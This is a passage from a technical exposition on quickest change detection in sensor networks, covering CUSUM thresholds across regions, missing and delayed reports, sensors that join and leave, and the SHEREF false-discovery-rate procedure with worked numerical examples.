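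Detection takes longer still when each sensor may respond with a different, unknown strength. For K such sensors, Halme and Koivunen quote a worst-case lower bound on information times delay of about ln(ARL) + (K/2) × ln ln(ARL). For 100 sensors and an ARL of 10,000, the first term is 9 and the second is 111. The formula is accurate only for very large ARLs, so the second term indicates that the added delay could be large but doesn't predict its size. Still, the bound suggests that it is worth having a rough model of how the signal fades with distance, which would replace the hundred unknown strengths with two or three unknown numbers.

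### Cities and villages

Most events are local, so the fusion centre can watch a list of regions and ignore scattered sets of sensors. It runs one CUSUM per region on the pooled reports from that region's sensors. Suppose a city has 200 phones, a village has three, and an event reaches every phone in its region. If the centre watched only one of these regions, it would need one minute to detect an event in the city or ten minutes in the village.

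Suppose the network covers 1,000 regions and is still allowed only one false alarm a week in total. Each region may then raise a false alarm only once in 10 million minutes, or 19 years. In terms of the weights above, each region has p = 1/1,000, which raises every threshold by ln 1,000 = 6.9, from 9.2 to 16.1.

| Phones in the region | Delay if watched alone | Delay as one of 1,000 regions |
|---|---|---|
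| 1 | 30 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 200 | 1 minute | 1 minute |

This has little effect on the city, because a single minute of an event brings it about 62 units of evidence. Detection in the village takes seven minutes longer. In a five-minute event, the village sends fifteen reports. Starting from zero, its CUSUM generally needs at least thirteen of them to be 1s to reach the threshold, which happens in about one such event in 3,500. The network therefore includes the village but gives it almost no protection against short events.

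The city's figure of 62 units assumes that the phones' reports are independent. It corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10²⁷, which is not credible for phones that share power cuts, traffic and loud concerts. The false alarm near Acapulco, in which 108 phones responded, shows how detection can fail in a dense area. Raising the city's threshold from 16.1 to 30 would add a safety margin, and the system would still warn in the first minute of more than 99% of events.

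### Equal false alarms or equal delay

Using the same threshold everywhere gives every region roughly the same false alarm rate but very different detection delays. The opposite policy varies the threshold so that every region has the same delay. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 regions are villages with three phones each and the other 100 are cities with 200 each.

| Policy | Village delay | City delay | False alarms |
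|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold everywhere, 16.1 | 17 minutes | 1 minute | One a week in the whole network |
| Village threshold cut to 4.7 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | About one every 9 hours in each village |
| Village threshold cut to 0.9 | 2 minutes | 1 minute | One every 13 minutes in each village |
| City threshold raised to about 1,070 | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | A tenth fewer than with the same threshold |

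Lowering the villages' threshold shortens their delay but increases false alarms exponentially. Halving a village's delay this way makes its false alarms about 3,000 times as frequent. Raising the cities' threshold equalizes the delays by making the cities wait longer, which benefits no one. Fellouris and Sokolov warn against thresholds proportional to each sensor's information, which amounts to equalizing delays. The least informative sensor then determines the false-alarm rate, and once the operator has raised all the thresholds to control that rate, every sensor is as slow as the worst one. They prefer thresholds that lengthen each sensor's delay by the same proportion relative to its own best delay. This rule is fair in their sense, but it doesn't aim for equal protection and can leave the village waiting far longer than the city.

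Unequal weights help if the sparse regions are few. With ten villages and 990 cities, the operator could give the villages 90% of the false-alarm allowance. The villages' detection delay would fall from 17 minutes to 12, and each would have a false alarm about every eleven weeks instead of every 19 years. The cities' delay would stay at one minute. With 900 villages, there is almost nothing to redistribute, and giving them the cities' entire allowance would shorten each village's delay by about seven seconds.

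Adding sensors works better than any choice of threshold, since going from three phones to six halves a village's detection delay without adding false alarms. Pooling neighbouring villages can also shorten the delay. If an event reaches ten villages at once, their thirty phones can detect it in under two minutes. If it reaches only one, noise from the 27 phones in the other villages masks the signal from its three. The operator can therefore monitor single villages and groups at the same time. Adding 100 groups to a list of 1,000 regions raises the thresholds by only 0.1.

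If sensors can move, the fusion centre can choose where to send them. In *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection*, Srivastava, Pasqualetti and Bullo (2012) run one CUSUM per region on observations from a few patrolling vehicles. In their simulations, sending vehicles more often to regions where an event looked likely beat a fixed random patrol. Halme and Koivunen describe a simpler rule for a single mobile sensor, which stays in a region until its CUSUM returns to zero and then moves to the next. The rule's delay exceeds the optimum by an amount that does not grow with the ARL but can still be large. In the running example, the sensor stays in a quiet region for 1.7 reports on average, so a tour of 1,000 regions takes more than a day, even with no travel time.

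The right limit on false alarms also depends on who receives them. If each warning goes only to the affected village, one false alarm a year per village might be tolerable. That limit needs a threshold of 13.2 and gives a delay of 14 minutes, but the operator would see about three false alarms a day across the network.

The operator can also limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged regions that are flagged wrongly. One false alarm a week is about 52 a year. With one real event a year, about 98% of alarms are false, and with 500 real events only about 10% are. Halme and Koivunen explain that an operator who knows how often events occur can use one rule for all regions, and that warning when the probability of an event, given the reports, reaches 95% should keep the share of false alarms to at most 5% on average. Without that knowledge, limiting the FDR is very demanding.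 If no event ever happens, a single alarm makes the false share 100%, so the operator has to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Thresholds then have to rise with time, as with the lifetime bounds above.

### Events that spread

When an event starts at one sensor and reaches the others later, evidence accumulates slowly at first and then faster. Suppose the event reaches one more phone every minute, in an order the fusion centre knows. After t minutes the total evidence is about 0.311 × t(t + 1)/2. It passes 9.2 in the eighth minute and 16.1 in the tenth, so correcting for 1,000 regions delays detection by two minutes here, compared with seven in the village.

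The order in which sensors see an event is rarely known. Kurt and Wang (2017), in *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern*, note that ten sensors allow 3.6 million orders, and they propose estimating the order from the reports as they arrive. *Bayesian Quickest Detection of Propagating Spatial Events* (2021) lists models that assume partial knowledge, such as a wave that starts at a random place and spreads at an unknown speed. Rovatsos, Veeravalli and colleagues (2019), in *Quickest Detection of Growing Dynamic Anomalies in Networks*, assume only that the fusion centre knows how many sensors the event affects at the start and at the end. They measure delay along the least favourable path and find a rule that is optimal for very large ARLs.

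Geography can considerably reduce the number of sensor sets to search. *Quickest Detection of Dynamic Events in Networks* (2018) assumes that an event always occupies a connected part of the network and spreads along its links. A row of 100 sensors has only 5,050 connected stretches. With equal weights, not knowing which stretch is affected raises the evidence needed by 8.5 units, compared with 69 if any set of sensors could be affected.

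Sum-CUSUM did worse than the search when all sensors saw the event together, but Xie and Siegmund note that it suits staggered arrivals because each sensor has its own starting moment. If the spread may stop at any point, the first local alarm is hard to beat, because in the worst case the event never leaves the first sensor and there is nothing to pool. For earthquakes, the choice depends on the reporting interval. The waves take about seven seconds to cross a region, which is negligible for phones that report every minute but not for phones that report every second.

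### Events that move

Some events, such as an intruder walking through a building, move from one sensor to the next. No sensor is affected for long, so local CUSUMs keep returning to zero. *Quickest Detection of Moving Anomalies in Sensor Networks* (Rovatsos, Moustakides and Veeravalli, 2020) assumes that the event always affects the same number of sensors but follows an unknown path. Its rule averages the likelihood ratio over the event's possible locations in each round and feeds that average into one CUSUM for the whole network. For identical sensors, the rule exactly minimizes the worst-case delay. For unequal sensors, the average needs unequal weights because the worst path may stay near the least informative sensors, and the rule is then optimal only for very large ARLs.

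With ten of the example's phones and an event that affects one at a time, the averaged ratio for a round with k 1s is (2 + k)/3. A round with a single 1 leaves the evidence unchanged, and a round with two multiplies it by only 1.33. The information per round is 0.048, compared with 0.311 for a phone known to be affected. The Brownian formula, which was accurate for weak signals, gives a delay of about 110 minutes at an ARL of 10,000 minutes.

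If the event stayed at one unknown phone among the ten, the delay would be about 30 minutes, compared with 23 if the phone were known. For a stationary event, not knowing the place adds ln 10 = 2.3 units to the evidence needed, once. For a moving event, it reduces the evidence gained in every round, because the reports from one minute do not show where the event will be in the next. Limits on the movement would help. If an intruder can only pass to a neighbouring room, recent reports narrow down the possible places, and the delay should fall somewhere between those for a stationary event and a freely moving one.

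## Reports that are missing, lost or late

So far, each sensor in the running example has sent one report a minute and the fusion centre has received it immediately. In practice, batteries run flat, and radio links drop messages or deliver them out of order. The centre can assign a likelihood ratio to a minute with no report, just as it does to a report.

### Gaps unrelated to the event

If a sensor is equally likely to be silent whatever it has just seen, the likelihood ratio for a missing report is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the centre leaves the CUSUM score W unchanged. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. The reports that arrive still follow the quiet distribution until an event begins, so the false-alarm guarantee holds when measured in reports received.

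The detection delay is inversely proportional to the fraction of reports that arrive. If 30% arrive, each minute of an event adds on average 0.3 × 0.311 = 0.093 units of evidence. With a threshold of ln 10,000 = 9.2, the simple formula then gives a delay of about 100 minutes, compared with 30 minutes when every report arrives.

False alarms also become rarer in clock time. When only 30% of reports arrive, an ARL of 10,000 reports lasts about 23 days instead of a week. An operator who can accept one false alarm a week can lower the threshold by ln(1/0.3) = 1.2, which cuts the delay to about 86 minutes. If the arrival rate varies, a single ARL does not show how the false-alarm rate and the delay vary with it. Suppose a link delivers half the reports sent by day and a tenth of those sent at night. An ARL of 10,000 reports still lasts about 23 days, but false alarms are five times as frequent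 by day, and an event takes five hours to detect at night compared with one hour by day.

Filling the gaps with guesses is much worse than skipping them. If the centre repeats the last report until a new one arrives, a single 1 followed by five gaps counts as six 1s, which is enough to cross a threshold of 7.0. At a 30% arrival rate, about one in six reports of 1 is followed by five or more gaps, so false alarms occur at least once every 200 minutes or so.

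Liu and Chen (2026), in *Graph-Based Change-Point Detection for Partially Observed High-Dimensional Data*, measured the same effect in recorded data. They generated 200 observations of 50 numbers each, with no change in the sequence. They then deleted some of the numbers and filled each gap with the average of its nearest neighbours in time. Two standard tests with a 5% false-alarm limit reported a change in 98% to 100% of runs when 30% of the numbers were missing, and in 29% to 46% when 10% were. This happens because the filled-in values resemble their neighbours, which the tests register as structure in the data. Filling each gap with the sensor's overall average kept false alarms near 5% for one of the tests, but that test's chance of finding a real shift in the average fell from 46% to 24%.

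### Silence as evidence

Suppose that sensors report in 90% of minutes when there is no event and in only 50% during an event, perhaps because the event damages power lines. A minute without a report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the evidence. The arrival of a report has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, which subtracts 0.59 whether the report is a 1 or a 0. In total, a 1 adds 0.80 and a 0 subtracts 0.99.

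During an event, the silences and arrivals supply 0.511 units a minute on average, and the contents of the reports supply another 0.156, for a total of 0.667. Using both gives a delay of 14 minutes, compared with 59 minutes for the contents alone.

An unrelated outage produces the same silence as an event and can cause a false alarm. Six silent minutes in a row take W from zero past 9.2, whether the cause is an earthquake or a loose cable. If ten sensors share a router, losing it for one minute adds 16 to W and raises the alarm immediately. If a partial fault lowers the arrival rate in quiet conditions from 90% to below about 66%, W tends to climb even without an event.

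The centre can guard against false alarms by assuming a higher rate of silence during quiet periods, just as it can use an upper limit on the rate of 1s in those periods. The table compares three choices for one sensor, with a threshold of 9.2.

| Silence the centre allows for in quiet | Score for a silent minute | Delay for an event | Silent minutes that raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores silence | 0 | 59 minutes | Any number is harmless |
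| Up to 30% of minutes | +0.51 | 38 minutes | 19 |
| 10% of minutes | +1.61 | 14 minutes | 6 |

The guarantee in the middle row holds as long as the link loses no more than 30% of reports in quiet times and the losses are independent. A long outage breaks this guarantee too, but takes longer to do so. Information from outside the sensors, such as the network operator's own fault reports, would probably help more here than any adjustment to the scores.

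Whether a change in the gaps alone should count as an event depends on what the system is for. Liu and Chen include the pattern of gaps in the data they test, so a change in that pattern counts as a change. *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) tests only for a shift in the average of the values. In its simulations, the probability governing the gaps moved from 0.7 to 0.9 halfway through the record, and the false positive rate stayed between 3% and 6%. This kind of test suits users who regard outages as a nuisance, but it would miss a disaster if the only sign were that sensors stopped reporting.

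### Sensors that report only when they notice something

Many sensors save power by sending only their 1s. For these sensors, skipping the silences is a serious mistake. Each 1 adds 1.386, nothing is ever subtracted, and the seventh 1 crosses the threshold of 9.2. In quiet periods, this causes a false alarm after 70 minutes on average. Scoring the silences as 0s gives an ARL of about 90,000 minutes at the same threshold. The guarantee fails when silences are skipped because every report received has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the average in quiet periods is no longer 1.

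The remedy is to subtract 0.405 for each minute in which a sensor is on duty but silent. Phone networks use regular "active" signals to check which sensors are on duty. If a sensor has failed but the centre still counts it as on duty, then during an event it subtracts more each minute than a working sensor adds on average. Sensors that leave permanently need separate treatment.

Lost messages make silence even weaker evidence that nothing is happening. If the link drops a fifth of all messages, a 1 arrives in 8% of quiet minutes and 32% of event minutes. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.68/0.92 and subtracts 0.30, and the detection delay rises from 30 minutes to 39. If the centre doesn't account for the losses and keeps subtracting 0.405, false alarms stay within the planned rate, but detecting an event takes about 55 minutes.

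### Detection over a lossy link

A transmitter can resend a message until it gets through. *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (KV, Baba and colleagues, 2025) analyses this arrangement with factory machines in mind, where the fault that makes a machine vibrate may also disturb its radio signal.

One model divides time into short slots. In each slot, the sensor takes a measurement with probability r and adds it to a queue. The transmitter sends the oldest measurement in the queue and repeats it until the receiver acknowledges it. Each attempt succeeds with probability p₀ before the change and p₁ after it. The receiver has both probabilities, the distributions of the measurements before and after the change, and the initial length of the queue. It can also distinguish a failed attempt from a slot in which the sensor sent nothing. The sensor must measure less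 often than the link can deliver, or the queue grows without limit.

Their detector is a CUSUM that combines the outcomes of attempts with the measurements themselves. Each successful attempt adds ln(p₁/p₀), each failed one adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), and an empty slot adds nothing. When a measurement arrives, the detector also adds its log-likelihood ratio. Some measurements that arrive just after the change were taken before it and waited in the queue. The detector scores them as if they were new, which slightly delays detection, but this extra delay becomes negligible as the threshold grows.

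KV and colleagues show that the information per slot is

r × (information per attempt / p₁ + information per measurement)

because each measurement needs 1/p₁ attempts on average. The delay is about ln(ARL) divided by this figure, and no rule can do better in the limit of very large ARLs.

Suppose the running example's sensor measures in 30% of slots, the transmitter retries until each measurement arrives, and the link's success rate falls from 90% to 50% during an event. Each attempt carries 0.511 units and each measurement 0.311, so a slot carries an average of 0.3 × (0.511/0.5 + 0.311) = 0.40 units and the delay is about 23 slots. If the transmitter tries each measurement only once, the delay is 46 slots. With retries, a detector that ignores the link and scores only the measurements needs about 100 slots.

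Most of that gain depends on knowing how an event affects the link. If a lorry parks in front of the antenna and cuts the success rate to 50% while the machine has no fault, the detector accumulates 0.24 units per slot and raises a false alarm after about 39 slots. The method suits a machine whose faults are known to disturb its radio, and I expect few other systems to have both success rates on record.

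The sensor can also measure too often, which backs up the queue, though measuring rarely means a long wait for the first measurement after the change. In simulations by KV and colleagues with a success rate of about 60%, the delay rose sharply as the measuring rate approached the success rate, so the best measuring rate was below it.

### Saving observations on purpose

Operators leave some gaps deliberately, because measuring and transmitting drain batteries. The simplest way to save power is to skip reports at random, but this delays detection as much as random losses do. Skipping them when there is little evidence of an event works better.

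Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, assumed a known prior probability that the event starts at any given moment. Their detector tracks the probability that an event is under way. It takes observations only while that probability is above a lower threshold, and raises an alarm when it reaches an upper one. While the sensor is off, the probability rises because an event may have begun unseen, and the sensor switches on again once the probability passes the lower threshold. This method saved up to 70% of the observations before the event, and its detection delay was within 10% of that of a detector that observes continuously.

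*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) removes the prior on the change time and lets the detection statistic W fall below zero. While W is negative, the sensor stays off and W rises by a fixed amount μ per slot. When W reaches zero, the sensor switches on and its observations update W as usual. The further W falls below zero, the longer the sensor stays off.

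With μ = 0.1, a 0 that arrives when W is zero lowers W to −0.405 and switches the running example's sensor off for five minutes. In quiet times the sensor is on about 26% of the time. The reports it takes produce an ordinary CUSUM, so false alarms are nearly four times as far apart in clock time, and the operator can lower the threshold to compensate. The table compares designs with an ARL of 10,000 minutes.

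| Design | Share of quiet minutes observed | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 22 minutes |
| On-off control, μ = 0.1 | 26% | 28 minutes |
| Coin toss | 26% | 67 minutes |

On-off control takes up to five minutes longer to detect an event that begins just after the sensor switches off. The extra delay from the off periods stays about the same as the ARL increases, which is why Banerjee and Veeravalli could prove the method asymptotically optimal for any fixed share of observations.

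The method depends even more than CUSUM on an accurate event distribution, because it uses the likelihood ratio to choose when to rest the sensor as well as when to warn. If a weak event raises the rate of 1s only to 0.2, W still falls on average, so the sensor is off for much of the event. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) extends the method to unknown event distributions.

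Instead of switching off, a detector can switch to a sensor that uses less power. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, describe a battery-powered intruder alarm with a camera and a motion sensor. The camera runs while the score is at or above zero. When the score falls below zero, the motion sensor takes over until its readings bring the score back up or it has taken a set number of them. The worst-case detection delay is at most a constant longer than if the camera ran all the time.

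If transmitting takes much more energy than measuring, the sensor can take every reading and send only the informative ones, which engineers call censoring. In *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (Ren, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), each sensor keeps back readings whose likelihood ratio falls inside a set interval. The centre has the interval, so it can calculate how probable silence is with and without an event, and it scores silence accordingly. When the score passes a set level, the centre instructs the sensors to send every reading.

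They simulated three sensors whose average reading rises by half a standard deviation. Sending 40% of readings in quiet times lengthened the delay by about 1.2 slots, and sending 10% lengthened it by 7 slots at an ARL of 10,000. For comparison, the Brownian formula gives a delay of about 19 slots when the sensors send everything and about 130 when they send a random 10%. These results assume that no reports are lost. If some are, the centre has to allow for the losses when it scores silence, as with the sensors that send only 1s.

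Adaptive designs also need fast communication with the sensors. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling Policy for Quickest Change Detection with Observation-Switching Cost*, give the example of geostationary satellites, where a signal takes 600 to 800 milliseconds to go up and back. A ground station that waits for each reading before choosing the next gets fewer than two readings a second from sensors that can take over a thousand. A schedule fixed in advance can't adapt to the evidence, but it uses every reading and may well detect the change sooner.

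### Late and out-of-order reports

A late report still carries its full evidence, but the centre has to process it in the order the reports were made, because CUSUM resets at zero. Four 0s followed by four 1s take W from zero to 5.5, while the same reports in the opposite order leave it at 3.9. The centre can keep the recent values of W, go back to the minute when the sensor made the late report, add its score and recalculate from there.

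Premkumar, Prasanthi and Kumar (2011), in *Delay Optimal Event Detection on Ad Hoc Wireless Sensor Networks*, compared two methods of handling delayed reports from sensors that measure simultaneously and compete for one radio channel. In the first method, the centre waits for every sensor's report from a given moment, then processes the batch as if it were fresh. They proved that, with regular sampling, the best detector for this method is the same as without a network. The total delay is the wait for the next measurement, plus the time the batch spends in the network, plus the usual detection delay. In the second method, the centre uses each report from the current batch as it arrives, rolling its score back to the time of the measurement and then forward to the present. The best threshold for this method depends on how many reports are still in transit.

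Waiting for complete batches is simple, but it delays every batch until the slowest sensor has reported. Suppose ten phones report every minute, and each report has a 90% chance of arriving within the minute and, if it is late, a 90% chance of arriving in each later minute. All ten arrive on time in only 35% of minutes, and the last report is on average 0.76 minutes late. A phone with a flat battery holds up the batch for ever. The centre therefore needs a deadline, after which it scores a missing report as silence.

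Lateness causes no extra false alarms if it doesn't depend on what the reports contain. Quiet reports all follow the same distribution, so their order doesn't matter, and KV and colleagues conclude that the threshold is the same whatever order the queue uses. Lateness that depends on content can cause false alarms. For example, if a sensor sends each 1 immediately but its 0s in an hourly bundle, the centre receives only 1s for up to an hour. It must either wait for the bundle before scoring them or count the minutes in between as 0s.

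When a backlog builds up, the transmitter can send the newest measurement first. The receiver then puts the measurements back in order and recomputes the score each time. KV and colleagues proved that if higher readings always favour an event, the score under this policy tends to be at least as high at every moment as under oldest-first. They only conjecture that the alarm also comes sooner. The advantage lasts only until the queue empties, because by then the receiver has the same data either way. With sensors of unequal quality, they did better by sending the most informative of the last two measurements, and choosing from the last five added little.

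Changing the alarm threshold cannot remove the time reports spend in transit. If every report takes ten minutes to arrive, the alarm comes ten minutes later. When reviewers label AI outputs weeks afterwards, this wait can outweigh all other sources of delay. Late reports also complicate counting false alarms, because an event may begin while earlier reports that wrongly suggested one are still in transit. If those reports trigger an alarm, Premkumar and colleagues count it as false, even though an event is under way when it sounds.

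## Sensors that join and leave

The fusion centre can treat silence as evidence only if it has a record of which sensors are active, and in a volunteer network that changes all day. Phones start monitoring when their owners plug them in and stop when someone picks them up. Volunteers also install and delete the app.

A fixed threshold works poorly when sensors join and leave. For example, the centre could warn whenever at least forty phones send a 1 in the same minute. This rule would suit Santiago's average of 183 phones if they behaved like the example's 0.1/0.4 sensors.

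| Phones on duty | Average 1s in a quiet minute | Average 1s in an event minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20 | Almost never warns |
| 183 | 18 | 73 | Works well |
| 400 | 40 | 160 | False alarm in about half of all quiet minutes |

No other threshold on the count would work at every hour. The number of phones varies eightfold, but an event raises the rate of 1s only fourfold, so a quiet minute with 400 phones produces more 1s than an event minute with 50.

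The detector can handle phones joining and leaving if it has a list of the phones on duty. When there is no event, each minute's likelihood ratio averages 1 whichever phones took part, so a pooled CUSUM with threshold ln(ARL) keeps its false-alarm guarantee. The detection delay still varies with the time of day because the number of phones on duty changes. At an ARL of 10,000 minutes, a neighbourhood detects an event in about three minutes with ten phones on duty at night, and in about fifteen minutes with two on duty by day.

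### Counting without a denominator

Some fusion centres never get a list of the sensors that can report to them. *Distributed Detection and Fusion in a Large Wireless Sensor Network* (Niu and Varshney, 2005) considers sensors scattered over a battlefield by an aircraft. Some land out of radio range or run out of battery, and the rest save power by sending a 1 when they decide a target is present and nothing otherwise. The centre therefore knows how many 1s arrived, but not how many sensors could have sent one.

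They assume that the number of working sensors follows a Poisson distribution with a known mean, and the centre warns when the count of 1s reaches a threshold. Setting the threshold requires only the mean number of sensors and how often each sensor reports a 1 when no target is present. The optimal test on the count also requires the strength of the target's signal and how it fades with distance. In every case they tried, the likelihood ratio rose with the count, so the threshold rule did exactly as well as the optimal test.

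Not knowing the number of sensors has only a small effect in this model. The probability of twenty or more 1s in a quiet minute is 0.20% with exactly 100 of the example's sensors, and 0.35% with a Poisson number averaging 100. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Detection in a Random Sensor Field* (Niu and Varshney, 2008) extends the analysis to small networks and to radio links that sometimes flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. If 1% of messages flip, the example's quiet rate rises from 0.1 to 0.108, and the centre has to set its threshold for the higher rate.

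A Poisson-distributed number of sensors varies little, though. With a mean of 183, it would nearly always lie between 140 and 225, whereas Santiago's number ranges from 50 to over 400. *Asymptotic Properties of One-Bit Distributed Detection with Ordered Transmissions* (2011) allows for a wider spread, in which the ratio of the actual number to the typical number stays random however large the network grows. Santiago seems closer to this case. A bigger network then doesn't help a centre that receives only the count, because the counts during quiet periods and events grow together and still overlap.

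*Further Results on Decision Fusion in Censoring Sensor Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2011) modifies the likelihood-ratio rule for use when the centre has no information about the network's size. If sensors have the resources to send an occasional "active" signal, doing so is probably the better solution.

### Newcomers and leavers

A detector that learns each sensor's normal behaviour from that sensor's own record has nothing to compare a new sensor's first reports with. If the sensor joins after an event has begun, its record contains only reports made during the event, so it shows no change.

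Both difficulties disappear if the centre has the phone's quiet distribution, f₀, because it then compares each report with f₀ instead of with the phone's past reports. A phone that joins in the middle of an event adds 0.311 units of evidence per report from its first minute. But the centre has to estimate f₀ from other phones, and the new phone may be somewhere noisier, such as on top of a refrigerator. An hour of probation would supply sixty reports, enough to estimate the phone's own quiet rate with a standard error of about 0.04. If an event is under way during that hour, however, the centre will record the event as the phone's normal state. Using an upper limit on the quiet rate, as in the earlier discussion of unknown distributions, avoids this error but slows detection.

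Evidence can also be lost when a sensor leaves. A pooled CUSUM keeps the evidence for the whole region, but if each phone keeps its own score, that score is lost when the phone leaves. The problem is worse in networks without a centre, where neighbouring devices exchange numbers until they agree on an average. In *Distributed Coordination Algorithms with Efficient Communication for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Hu, Johansson and Rikos (2026) have each departing device pass its stored total to a neighbour that is staying. Joining devices start with a value that keeps the network's totals correct. Every departing device needs at least one such neighbour, and the links have to connect the network over time, though not at every moment. The method can't recover the total from a phone whose battery dies suddenly, because the phone can't pass it on first.

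### Flagging changed sensors in a changing network

*Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) presents the most general procedure for this setting, called SHEREF. It looks for sensors that have changed, each with its own change point, and limits the false discovery rate (FDR) among the sensors it flags.

The active set consists of the sensors on duty at a given moment. The detector does not choose this set, and sensors may leave, join or return. At most K sensors can be active at once. A sensor's change point may come before the sensor joins, or may never occur.

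Each sensor has a score S, which starts at zero:

S = (1 + previous S) × L(x) if the sensor is on duty

S = previous S if it is absent

While the sensor is on duty this is the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion, and absence freezes it. The centre then divides by the time t since the network started:

E = S / t

E is an e-value because it averages at most 1 in quiet times. To choose which sensors to flag, the centre ranks those on duty from largest E to smallest. It then finds the largest rank r at which E is at least K/(α × r), where α is the FDR target, and flags the top r sensors. The table shows an example with K = 100 and α = 10%.

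| Rank | E-value | Needed at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 480 | 500 |
| 3 | 350 | 333 |
| 4 | 90 | 250 |
| 5 | 30 | 200 |

The third sensor meets its requirement, so the centre flags the top three, even though the first would not have passed alone. The requirement is easier to meet when the centre flags several sensors together, because one mistaken flag is then a smaller share of the total.

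The proof has three steps. First, a quiet sensor's S grows by 1 on average for each minute on duty and does not grow while the sensor is absent, so its mean S equals its expected time on duty. Second, at most K sensors are on duty in any minute, so the mean S values of all quiet sensors add up to at most K × t, even if thousands have passed through the network. Dividing by t shows that the mean E-values add up to at most K. Third, when the centre flags r sensors, each has an E-value of at least K/(α × r). Each wrongly flagged sensor therefore adds 1/r, which is at most α × E/K, to the false share. Adding these up over all quiet sensors and averaging gives an FDR of at most (α/K) × K = α. The proof does not require the sensors to be independent.

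The second step depends on the freezing. Lee and colleagues' printed definition of E is a sum over all possible starting moments, and read literally it adds 1 to S for every minute a phone is absent. A phone that joins a year-old network and sends a 1 would then immediately have an E-value of 4, compared with 4/525,600 under the recursion in their proof. The printed version gives newcomers much higher E-values, but it can break the guarantee. With 1,000 phones and 100 places, a controller could rest most phones and recall those with the highest scores, and the mean E-values of the phones on duty could then add up to more than 100. The printed algorithm refers to the sum, so it is unclear which version produced the simulation results.

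### The simulation

Lee and colleagues kept 100 sensors active for 30 steps, drawing on a pool of 1,000. Whenever a method flagged a sensor, a new one from the pool replaced it. They ran this 500 times with an FDR target of 10%.

In the first model, a change raises a sensor's average reading by three standard deviations of its own noise, and all sensors share some additional noise. In the second, each reading depends on the one before, and a change reverses the direction of that dependence. The two rival methods were AVP, which uses p-values that remain valid when the data are checked repeatedly, and D-FDR, which runs a CUSUM on each sensor with thresholds that rise over time. In their original settings, AVP assumes that every sensor stays active, and D-FDR assumes that sensors leave only when the method flags them. Neither has a guarantee when new sensors join.

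The non-discovery rate below is the share of unflagged sensors, counted over all steps, that had changed. The FDR reported is its highest value at any step.

| Method | FDR, model 1 | Non-discovery, model 1 | FDR, model 2 | Non-discovery, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHEREF | 1.3% | 21% | 0.4% | 45% |
| SHEREF-GD | 1.5% | 20% | 0.5% | 44% |
| SHEREF-TIPD | 8.1% | 11% | 2.3% | 39% |
| AVP | 1.2% | 53% | 0.4% | 58% |
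| D-FDR | 0.4% | 35% | 0.02% | 54% |

SHEREF misses fewer changed sensors than either rival, but its FDR in the first model is only about an eighth of the permitted level. The third step of the proof is loose because it treats a flagged sensor's E-value as if it only just reached the threshold. The two variants reduce this looseness by multiplying each E-value by a factor calculated from the known quiet distribution. SHEREF-GD needs no further assumptions but gains little. SHEREF-TIPD assumes that readings are independent over time and that the sensors' likelihood ratios tend to rise and fall together, and it nearly halves the non-discovery rate in the first model. The second model violates that assumption, so the 2.3% observed for SHEREF-TIPD there is not guaranteed.

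The test was easy. A three-standard-deviation shift gives around four units of evidence per reading, more than ten times what the example's sensor provides. The change points had a mean of nine steps, counted from the start of the run, so 88% of the sensors that joined at step 20 had already changed. By the last step, a rule that flagged every sensor would have been wrong only about 5% of the time. The test's 30 steps were also too few to show how much dividing by t hurts performance.

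### What the guarantee leaves out

SHEREF limits the FDR at each moment, not the time to the first false alarm. If no sensor has changed, every flag is false, so the FDR in a given minute is the chance of any flag in that minute. A 10% limit on that chance would by itself allow an average of 144 minutes with false flags per day.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that the conflict is general. When no change has occurred, the first alarm is always false, so any procedure with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of 100% at its first alarm, however late that alarm comes. Controlling the FDR at each fixed time doesn't help, because the time of the first alarm depends on the data.

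The rule does better than its guarantee, since Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that its ARL is infinite for a fixed set of sensors. This doesn't limit false alarms in the first week, but the proof can be adapted to show how they become less frequent over time. In a quiet network, any flag at minute t requires the scores S to add up to at least t × K/α. Their sum grows by at most K a minute on average, so if we stop at the first flag between minutes u and 2u, or at 2u if there is none, the sum averages at most 2u × K. A flag in that stretch requires a sum of at least u × K/α, so the chance of a false one is at most 2α. With α = 10%, that is a 20% limit between day 30 and day 60. The first day contains ten such doublings, whose limits add up to 200%, so the argument places no useful limit on that day.

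The guarantee also requires known distributions, and Lee and colleagues list removing this requirement as future work. If the true quiet rate in the example is 0.15, each report multiplies a quiet sensor's S by 1.17 on average, so the first step of the proof fails.

The cap on the network's size, K, matters less. Setting K at a million for a network of 1,000 adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 units to the evidence needed from a sensor, which takes about 22 minutes to collect. If the network outgrows its cap, the FDR limit rises in proportion to the average number of active sensors since the start, so a brief surge raises it only slightly.

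SHEREF is also poorly suited to detecting a shared event. Suppose ten phones in a year-old network of 100 feel the same earthquake. The ranking rule lowers the evidence each phone needs by ln 10, but each still has to collect 17.8 units by itself, which takes about 57 minutes. A CUSUM that pools the ten phones takes five minutes, even when 1,000 such regions are together allowed only one false alarm a week. The pooled CUSUM detects that something happened in the region but doesn't identify which sensors changed, as SHEREF does.

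### When the event decides who is on duty

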